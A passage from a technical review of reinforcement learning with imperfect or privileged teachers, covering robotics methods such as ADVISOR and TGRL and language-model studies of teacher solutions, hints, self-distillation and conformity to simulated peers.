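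The researchers used a smaller, weaker teacher to train a large network on 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds. A score of 100 means human performance on every task, and the teacher's score was 39.7. The table shows the large network's scores after 10 billion frames.

| Weight on the teacher | Score |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 40.8 |
| Falling from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
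| Falling from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically | 56.9 |

When the weight on imitation stayed constant, the learner ended up barely better than its teacher and well below a learner that had no teacher. It received the correct reward throughout, but the imitation term kept pulling it toward the teacher's actions. A badly chosen schedule for reducing the weight was also harmful, and two of the six schedules ended slightly below the score without a teacher.

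Schmitt and colleagues used population-based training to avoid choosing a schedule by hand. This method trains several agents at once, replaces weaker ones with copies of stronger ones, and makes small random changes to their settings. If agents with a lower λ earn more reward, a lower λ spreads through the population. The method takes a lot of computing power, since each agent needed its own graphics processor and 150 copies of the environment.

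It also worked when one of the teachers was bad. In one experiment each task had its own teacher, and the teacher for a game of laser tag against a single opponent had learned nothing because rewards were so rare. The weight for that teacher quickly fell to zero, and the learner still mastered the game, using skills from the teacher for a version with three opponents. But one weight per teacher cannot separate the situations where a teacher is right from those where it is wrong. These teachers also had no privileged information. In Poisoned Doors, where the teacher had such information, the combinations of imitation and reward that Weihs and colleagues tried still earned only −0.17.

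*Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) also combines a teacher term with reward. The learner, rather than the teacher, chooses the actions during training because this typically gives better results.

### Imitating only where imitation is possible

ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, sets a separate weight for every state:

L = w(s) × imitation loss + [1 − w(s)] × reward loss

w(s) = exp(−α d(s))

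The method trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using only what the learner can see, and d(s) measures how far this policy is from the teacher's choice. If the auxiliary policy can reproduce the teacher's action, d(s) is near 0 and the learner imitates. If it can't, the teacher is probably using hidden information, and the learner relies on reward instead. The designer chooses α, which sets how sharply the weight on imitation falls as d(s) grows.

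With four doors, the teacher picks one of the three unlocked doors with certainty, but the auxiliary policy can do no better than give each a probability of 1/3. The distance is then log 3, and with α = 2 the weight on imitation is 1/9. The code for door 1 never changes, so if the teacher supplies its digits once the learner has chosen that door, the auxiliary policy can learn them and the weight rises to nearly 1. This would explain how ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 when reinforcement learning alone never found the code.

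In Lava Crossing, the other task in the table, the agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The maximum reward is 1.

| Training | Poisoned Doors | Lava, reliable teacher | Lava, teacher acts randomly near the goal | Lava, dark until the learner uses a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Both, without ADVISOR | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0 |
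| ADVISOR variants | 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

ADVISOR's advantage was smaller on tasks not designed to expose the gap. In a realistic simulator where an agent has to find a type of object, it learned faster than reinforcement learning, but its final success rate was slightly lower (29.9% versus 31.6%).

ADVISOR coped with the erratic teacher because the learner could not predict its random actions, so the weight on them fell. A teacher that is wrong in a predictable way would be more dangerous. If it always took the worst action and the learner could see enough to predict that action, the auxiliary policy would copy it perfectly. The distance would be 0 and the weight 1, so the penalties would have no effect on the learner. Weihs and colleagues did not test such a teacher, but the result follows from their formula, which measures how well the learner can imitate the teacher, regardless of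 whether doing so earns reward.

The weight can also change too late. Shenfeld and colleagues ran their own version of ADVISOR in Tiger Door, and it did no better than pure imitation. The learner can copy its teacher exactly until the last fork, so the weight favours imitation until then, but the learner has to start its detour to the button earlier. In the dark version of Lava Crossing, the learner cannot follow the teacher even at the start, which is also where it needs to switch to the reward.

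### Comparing with a learner that has no teacher

TGRL, short for Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning, uses return to decide how much the teacher should count. Shenfeld and colleagues train two policies side by side. The main policy learns from reward and the teacher, and the auxiliary policy from reward alone. The main policy maximises

expected return − [α/(1 + λ)] × disagreement with the teacher

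and the algorithm regularly updates λ, which cannot fall below zero:

λ ← λ − μ[J(main) − J(reward only)]

J is now the expected return, μ sets the step size, and α is the teacher's maximum weight. With α = 1, μ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the teacher's weight is 0.5. If the main policy is ahead by 1, λ falls to 0.5 and the weight rises to 0.67. If it is instead behind by 2, λ rises to 2 and the weight falls to 0.33.

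The hardest test used a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a target position by touch alone. The teacher also received the pen's exact position and speed, so it never had to feel along the pen to find its position.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 78% |
| Reward only | 47% |
| Imitation only | 54% |
| TGRL | 73% |

TGRL also learned to use the button in Tiger Door. Its learners reached the goal in every trial, even with a teacher that succeeded only 40% of the time. The teacher's success rate mattered more in Lava Crossing, where a teacher with an 80% success rate produced learners that succeeded 97% of the time, and one with a 40% success rate produced learners that succeeded 65% of the time. These figures are averages over ten training runs.

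TGRL's weak point is its comparison with a policy trained on reward alone. Such training achieved nothing in Lava Crossing, and a policy that always fails is a weak baseline. If a learner with a bad teacher also earned nothing, the difference would be zero and the teacher would keep its weight. Shenfeld and colleagues partly address this by letting both policies learn from all the collected experience, so that the reward-only policy benefits from situations the teacher helped to reach, but they acknowledge that it may still fail to learn. TGRL also uses the same weight in every state, so the learner cannot rely on a teacher in one part of a task and ignore it in another.

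TGRL needs less tuning, since the same starting value of λ and the same step size worked in all the tasks. A rival method, COSIL, keeps the learner at a fixed distance from its teacher. It did comparably well on three of four tasks when the researchers chose the best of eight distances for each, but its average over all eight was much lower. The drawback of TGRL is that it needs a second policy, which collects half of the experience.

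If the teacher is consistently wrong, like the anti-expert in the sphere task, the main policy should soon earn less reward than even a reward-only policy that has learned to do nothing, and the teacher's weight should then shrink. The main policy would stop copying the teacher, but it still wouldn't know the correct order.

### Demonstrations as experience

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) drop the imitation term in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*. In their method, normalised actor-critic, the demonstrations include the rewards the teacher received. The learner uses these demonstrations as experience to estimate Q(s, a), the value of each action.

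Ordinary Q-learning does badly on such data. If every demonstration is good, the network learns that the demonstrated action has a high value, but nothing tells it that the other actions are worse. Normalised actor-critic therefore ties the policy to the values,

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/α)

and changes the weights in proportion to

[target − Q(s, a)] × [∇Q(s, a) − ∇V(s)]

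The target is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Here, α sets how random the policy is. A second update keeps V accurate.

The ∇V term does the normalising. Since ∇V is the average of ∇Q over all actions, weighted by their probabilities, two equally likely actions a and b give

∇Q(a) − ∇V = ½∇Q(a) − ½∇Q(b)

If the teacher chose a and the result was better than expected, the update raises the value of a and lowers the value of b by the same amount. The learner then prefers a, much as if it had imitated the teacher. If the result was worse than expected, the signs reverse and the learner moves away from the teacher's choice.

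In a small grid world, Gao and colleagues demonstrated only the longer of two safe paths to a goal. Their method, normalised actor-critic, and DQfD, a rival method with an imitation loss, both learned that path. When both then trained in the environment, normalised actor-critic found the shorter path, while DQfD kept to the longer one.

They also corrupted demonstrations in a racing game by replacing 30%, 50% or 80% of the teacher's actions with those a trained agent rated worst. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an anti-expert. At 30%, behavioural cloning degraded most, DQfD degraded somewhat less, and normalised actor-critic performed best. The paper reports similar results at 50% and 80%.

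There is no imitation weight to balance, but someone must still decide how long to train the learner on demonstrations before it starts to practise. A more serious limitation is that many collections of demonstrations, such as videos of human drivers, don't include rewards.

Recorded rewards can also mislead a learner if the teacher has privileged information. In Poisoned Doors, the teacher opens an unlocked door only when the door holds the prize, so every unlocked door it opens in the data is worth +2. A learner trusting these records would value every unlocked door at +2. Practice would correct the error, but the learner would still have to discover the code. Gao and colleagues did not test their method with privileged teachers.

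### Copying the wrong cue

The imitation gap arises when the learner sees too little, but a cloned policy can also fail because it sees too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving network whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings the light coincides with braking almost perfectly, so the network can predict the teacher's braking well from the light. On the road, it then brakes only if it is already braking. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to attend to a pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better.

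De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the teacher's previous action to the observations in five control tasks and video games. Prediction error on held-out demonstrations stayed near zero, and fell in Pong, but the policies earned less reward when they acted. The paper also cites earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the teacher better than one that didn't, but drove about half as far, with nearly twice as many collisions. A test on held-out demonstrations can therefore rank two policies in the wrong order.

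The remedy is to intervene by setting a cue oneself and watching what follows. If someone switched the light on by hand, the teacher would not brake, which would show that the light is an effect of braking. De Haan and colleagues train one network with randomly chosen parts of its input hidden, so that it contains a policy for every possible set of cues. To find the right set, they either ask the teacher what it would do in situations where these policies disagree, or run the policies and favour the sets of cues that earn higher returns.

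An observation with 30 features has 2³⁰ possible sets of features, about a billion, so the search scores each feature separately instead of trying every combination. In two control tasks, the search found the right features within tens of episodes by running the policies. In the video games, only searching by return worked. The researchers think querying the teacher failed there because agreement with a teacher is an imperfect substitute for reward.

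Running the policies works because a confused driver's own mistakes create situations where the light and the pedestrian don't appear together. The sphere agent's guides were always right during training, so it saw no comparable cases.

This method uses reward only to choose among policies that all copy the same teacher, so it can remove a misleading cue but cannot add an action the teacher never takes. In Tiger Door, for example, none of the candidate policies would go to the button. The method also needs observations that separate neatly into features, and de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading cues themselves.

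Later work tried to avoid using the returns. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat the teacher's previous action, and corrects them from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's starting state and use the results to decide which features to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the teacher. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide the network towards relevant parts of the image.

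Returns help only if the reward is correct. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which researchers learned the reward function from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. The learned rewards also depended on the wrong features, even with many comparisons. A policy corrected by such a reward could therefore come to rely on a different misleading cue.

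### What robotics has kept and changed

Teachers with privileged information remain standard in robotics because they make learning much easier. *MARCH* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to walk over sparse footholds. It first uses reinforcement learning to train a teacher that receives extra information in simulation, then trains the learner with a cloning loss on the teacher's actions. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) still collects a teacher's answers on the learner's own states, as DAgger does. One view can require different actions depending on what is hidden, so the method gives the learner a memory and a plan computed from the initial scene to make up for some of the missing information.

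The averaging result from Poisoned Doors still holds, and recent papers build on it. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher "inimitable" if the learner can acquire only the average of its actions, and trains teacher and learner together. The biggest change is where researchers try to fix the problem. According to *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), the usual repair is a further phase of reinforcement learning for the learner. The paper instead restricts the teacher during training to information the learner could also obtain. It reports better results than strong alternatives, though only in two environments designed to expose the gap.

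*RAIL* (2026) takes the same approach, using an internal representation that contains only what teacher and learner can both work out from their observations. In one of its examples, a grid, the learner has to turn to see neighbouring cells, but an unrestricted teacher sees them all and so never demonstrates turning. A teacher restricted to the shared representation has to turn to see too, so the learner can copy its searching along with the rest of its behaviour.

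This approach moves the difficulty to the teacher, which must now learn from reward how to gather information. In Tiger Door, a restricted teacher would have to discover the button. In Poisoned Doors, it would have to find one code among 59,049, a task that reinforcement learning alone failed to solve. The approach also requires control over how the teacher trains. A human driver or an existing navigation program can't be retrained to forget what it knows, so with such teachers the learner still needs its own reward.

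## Language models that learn from or alongside other models

Other models can guide a language model during training, when it learns from a stronger model's solutions or hints, or during use, when their answers appear in its prompt. In the first case, researchers can see what reinforcement learning adds. In the second, the model may already have learned from human text a habit of agreeing with others.

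### A teacher's solution among the model's own attempts

Reasoning models often train on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and each earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each attempt i with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / spread of rewards

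If the advantage A is positive, training makes the attempt's tokens (the word fragments the model writes one at a time) more likely. If all attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts and a 1% chance of success for each, all eight fail 92% of the time.

A teacher can fill this gap. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) replace one of the eight attempts with a solution by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Their method, LUFFY, calculates the advantage as the reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the spread. They discard teacher solutions with wrong answers, so the teacher's solution always gets a reward of 1.

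| Model's own correct attempts, out of seven | Advantage of teacher's solution | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | 0 | none wrong |

The teacher's influence on each problem therefore weakens as the model improves, without a schedule like the one Schmitt and colleagues had to tune for their game-playing agents. The formula would also push the model away from a wrong teacher solution once one of the model's own attempts succeeded, but the experiments used only correct teacher solutions.

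The model tended to reinforce the parts of the teacher's solution that it would have written anyway. When the model gives a token probability π, the update is limited by π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at π = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at π = 0.01. LUFFY multiplies this by 0.1/(π + 0.1)², which changes the two limits to 0.069 and 0.082, so unfamiliar steps count slightly more than familiar ones. Without this correction, the method lost its early lead over plain reinforcement learning.

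Yan and colleagues tested the trained models without any teacher. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Six maths benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation alone | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning plus an imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
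| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Outside maths, all three methods with a separate imitation stage or loss scored about ten points lower than reinforcement learning alone, while LUFFY scored only half a point higher. The paper's headline gain of 6.2 points is over an earlier published model. LUFFY also trained Llama-3.1-8B on hard problems where reinforcement learning alone ended up with no reward.

A strong teacher doesn't help every learner. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that LUFFY lowered the maths score of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B from 17.8 to 14.7, while GRPO without a teacher raised it to 21.9. They suspect that DeepSeek-R1's solutions were too different from what the small model would write.

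LUFFY's learner never receives the teacher's solution in its prompt, so it can't learn to wait for it. A model given a hint in its prompt, however, can respond to the hint directly, as the sphere agent responded to its guide.

### Why a model can come to need its hint

If every attempt at a problem fails, the trainer can add a hint and have the model try again. If some attempts then succeed, they provide a training signal for GRPO. But the update makes the successful solutions more likely given both the problem and the hint, and at test time the model sees only the problem.

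Xia and colleagues measure how much a solution τ depends on the hint by its hint reliance:

ρ(τ) = log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q)

They contrast a hint that suggests factoring an expression with one that gives the factorisation. The model might have thought of factoring by itself, but a solution that copies the finished step may be very unlikely without the hint. If p_h is the success rate with the hint, p the rate without it, and ρ the average reliance of the correct solutions, then

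p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

If half the hinted attempts succeed and e^ρ is 5, the model must succeed at least 10% of the time without the hint. If e^ρ is 500, this minimum falls to 0.1%.

Their method, HiLL, trains a second model to write the hints. It rewards hints that lead to a mixture of right and wrong attempts, and reduces the reward as reliance grows. In practice, it divides reliance by the length of the solution, whereas the guarantee depends on the total. A reliance of 0.01 per token barely reduces the hint's reward, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to ρ = 10, and the guaranteed success rate without the hint is then less than 1/20,000 of the rate with it.

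When the researchers removed the penalty for reliance, reliance rose steadily during training, much as the learner in Goal Cycle came to rely on its guides. But without the penalty, the hints also became longer and contained more of the algebra, so the rise may partly reflect more explicit hints instead of a more dependent model.

The table gives average maths scores with all hints withdrawn.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
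|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Scaf-GRPO, hints from an external teacher | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| SAGE, hints the model writes for itself | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Xia and colleagues write that both earlier hint methods improved on GRPO, but by these averages Scaf-GRPO did not. HiLL without the penalty still beat GRPO, so the model's growing reliance on hints limited its gains but did not leave it worse off than a model trained without them. The Goal Cycle learner lost a skill it had already shown. A similar loss could be hard to see in HiLL's results, because the researchers tested its models every 50 steps and reported the best result.

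A hint can also seem general but give away too much. For a geometry problem whose answer is 25, one of HiLL's published hints mentions a result "just above 25".

### Withdrawing the hints

The simplest way to withdraw hints is to give them only when the model fails. In SAGE, the method of *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model reads a reference solution and writes hints at three levels of detail. The trainer tries these in turn, but only on problems where every unaided attempt has failed, so the model stops getting hints for a problem once it sometimes solves it alone.

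*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed schedule instead. A stronger model divides each solution into steps and scores them by how hard they are to find and how much depends on them. The hardest problems start with the most steps as hints. Each time the model being trained has seen a problem a set number of times, the schedule removes the lowest-scoring remaining hint, and training continues after the last one is removed. This guarantees practice without hints, but a problem can lose its hints before the model can solve it. Tested without hints, the method's best 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.6 on six maths benchmarks, against 55.5 before this training. That gain reflects both the hints and reinforcement learning in general.

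How quickly hints are withdrawn matters, as it did for fading teacher losses in control tasks. *Teach to Learn* (2026) reports that fast withdrawal wastes useful early feedback, while slow withdrawal keeps the model training on rewards that the hints have distorted. In *ADHint* (2025), results were best when hints covered at most 20% of a solution, and longer hints made success too easy. *KnowRL* (2026) found that performance jumps when a hint supplies certain key knowledge, rather than rising steadily with the hint's length.

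### A teacher that has seen the answer

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher and learner are the same model with different prompts. The learner sees only the problem and writes a solution. The teacher also sees a reference solution, and computes probabilities for the next token at every point in the learner's attempt. Training then moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's. Like DAgger, this corrects the learner in situations it reaches itself, but the teacher has privileged information, so an imitation gap is possible. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) shows the teacher the structure of a solution instead of its full text, to reduce the mismatch.

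Giving the teacher a reference solution often adds little to on-policy self-distillation. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) compared teachers with and without the solution on 5,319 maths problems. Much of Qwen3-1.7B's improvement also occurred without it, while complete solutions added two percentage points in SmolLM3-3B. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave teachers the full solution, only the answer, or the solution to an unrelated problem. One of the models tested, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse in every condition.

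*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether such a teacher gives better advice. At points where an attempt had gone wrong, either the learner or the teacher chose how to continue. The teacher's choices raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the changes were +0.7 and −1.2 points, too small to be reliable. Having the answer may therefore not be enough for a teacher to guide a learner that lacks it.

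### How often models abandon a correct answer

Models can also follow others without any such training. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark built from 3,299 difficult multiple-choice questions. A model first answers alone, then again after six simulated peers all give the same answer. In some conditions, the prompt also includes earlier rounds in which the peers were always right or always wrong, but nobody tells the model which. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly alone but wrongly with peers.

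| Model | Peers wrong, no earlier rounds | Peers right earlier, now wrong | Peers wrong earlier, now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Average | 23.5 | 31.3 | 47.2 |

The last column has the highest average, but it doesn't measure copying. The peers' final answer and the model's own were both right, so a model could have succeeded by copying its peers or by ignoring them. Distrust of the peers, or confusion from the earlier wrong answers, would explain these errors better than copying would.

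In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments on group pressure, people conformed in about 32% of the critical trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). The rates for the models in the table are in a similar range, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. These models are now old, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) still found conformity in every frontier model it tested, mostly towards wrong answers close to what the model would have said.

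*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open-weight models on seven sets of questions and found that agreement among peers misled correct models much more easily than it corrected wrong ones.

### The size of the majority and the peers' past record

A larger majority doesn't always have more influence. When Weng and colleagues reduced the majority from six peers to three, Llama3-70B's error rate in the last condition fell from 69.9% to 32.6%, but that condition is weak evidence of how often models adopt wrong answers. A single dissenting peer made Qwen2-72B abandon more correct answers, 39.9% compared with about 30%. In the 2026 tests of frontier models, ten peers were often no more persuasive than five.

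Wrong peers are generally more persuasive if they were right in earlier rounds. Llama3-70B abandoned 14.7% of its correct answers when there were no earlier rounds, 33.9% after one round in which the peers were right, and 44.4% after five such rounds. Gemma2-27B showed the opposite effect.

In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) used their benchmark, KAIROS, to vary the peers' record in smaller steps. They recorded a model's own answers, then simulated peers that had agreed with it in none, some or all of the earlier rounds. They call this agreement trust, although a peer that agrees with a mistaken model is also mistaken. When the peers gave a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B abandoned 32.5% of its correct answers if they had always disagreed with it before, and 46.0% if they had always agreed. When they gave the least plausible wrong answer, the figures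 were 26.4% and 48.8%. Peers that had always agreed with the model could therefore mislead it even with an answer it had considered unlikely, which fits poorly with the 2026 finding that distant answers have almost no effect.

Prompts can reduce conformity, but not reliably. When Weng and colleagues asked models to recheck their answers, Llama3-70B's conformity rate with previously reliable peers fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, while Qwen2-72B's rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) points out that a model told to favour its own answer will reject peers whether they are right or wrong. Reasoning through the question first gives the model its own answer to compare with those of its peers.

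### Reinforcement learning beside right and wrong peers

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most similar to the sphere agent's. They trained small models with GRPO and rewarded only correct final answers. Every problem came with the answers of two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and a record of five earlier rounds. After training, the researchers changed the peers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems.

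| Peers during the test | Model sees answers only | Model also sees peers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong, as in training | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Reliable peer now wrong, unreliable one now right | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

The same model scored 64.9% when it trained without peers and 5.4% when it had peers and both were wrong, so it would have done far better in that case by ignoring them. In training, one of the peers' two answers had always been correct, so the model did not need to look for a third. The percentages fit a test set as small as 37 problems, where 5.4% would mean two correct answers, but even then the drop is far too large to be chance.

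The experiment shows that the trained model depends on its peers, but not how much of that dependence came from reinforcement learning. Before training, the model scored 67.6% with peers and 51.4% alone, so it was already using their answers. Comparing its scores before and after training when both peers are wrong would show how much dependence the training added.

When the two peers swapped roles, accuracy fell only a little, so the model had mostly judged the current answers and ignored the record. Zhou and colleagues therefore had models assess each peer from the record before they saw the new question, and rewarded them for identifying the reliable one. This should help as long as peers stay consistent. But a model that trusts a good record is easier to mislead when a previously reliable peer starts giving wrong answers, as BenchForm's second condition shows.

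Training can also include cases in which most peers are wrong. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trained a model this way to read several candidate solutions and write a final answer, again with reward only for correctness. On four sets of competition problems, the trained model did better than both majority voting and the same model without this training. The sphere agent's developers similarly proposed training with guides that are sometimes wrong. However, recovering a correct minority answer is easier than finding the correct answer when every peer is wrong.

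### How far the comparison with following agents holds

The sphere agent and the model with two peers both learned with a cue that was reliable throughout training, and both failed when it stopped being reliable. The agent received a penalty at each wrong sphere, but a language model normally gets no reward when people use it. A model that keeps agreeing with wrong peers is therefore not ignoring penalties, and it can check the answer only by reasoning or using tools.

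Without such a check, changing its answer may be sensible. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model and three independent peers are each right 70% of the time. If all three peers disagree with the model, the odds that the model is right are

(0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7)³ ≈ 0.18

or a probability of about 16%, so it should switch. If the peers are copies that always give the same answer, they count as one, and the odds are even. A conformity rate alone can't distinguish reasonable deference from dependence. In BenchForm, the wrong answers are unanimous by design, so deference that would often pay elsewhere always counts as an error.

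Llama3-70B's conformity also depended partly on how the prompt described its role. Weng and colleagues replaced the usual prompt, which describes the model as a helpful assistant, with ones that encourage independent thinking. The share of initially correct answers that the model kept in both conditions with earlier rounds rose from 28.6% to 40.0%. A few words could therefore change its conformity without new training, whereas the sphere agent had no comparable input.

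BenchForm tested finished models, so its results can't separate the effects of human text, instruction training and reinforcement learning. Comparing models before and after training is more informative. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studied a system in which one model plans and another works out the solution. After the two trained together with reinforcement learning, the second model influenced the result less than before and often wrote nothing at intermediate steps. This is good evidence that training can make a model leave work to its partner, although the study measured influence, not the score when the partner fails.

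Song and colleagues compared models before and after training on their own benchmark. Supervised training to reproduce correct answers given in a social setting reduced the share of correct answers the models kept under peer influence by about 16 percentage points. After training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, that share was within one point of its original level.

The paper nevertheless concludes that GRPO reduced relative robustness, because it measures the loss of accuracy as a fraction of the model's accuracy alone. This relative loss can grow even if the model responds to its peers in the same way as before. In a hypothetical example, a model with peers keeps 70% of its correct answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. If it is right 50% of the time alone, it scores 45% with peers, a relative loss of 10%. If training raises its accuracy alone to 70%, it scores 55% with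 peers, a relative loss of 21%, because it has more correct answers to lose.

The peers in that training were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, whereas Zhou and colleagues' models always had one correct answer to choose. This difference may explain why resistance changed little in one study and collapsed in the other, but the studies also used different models, questions and measures.
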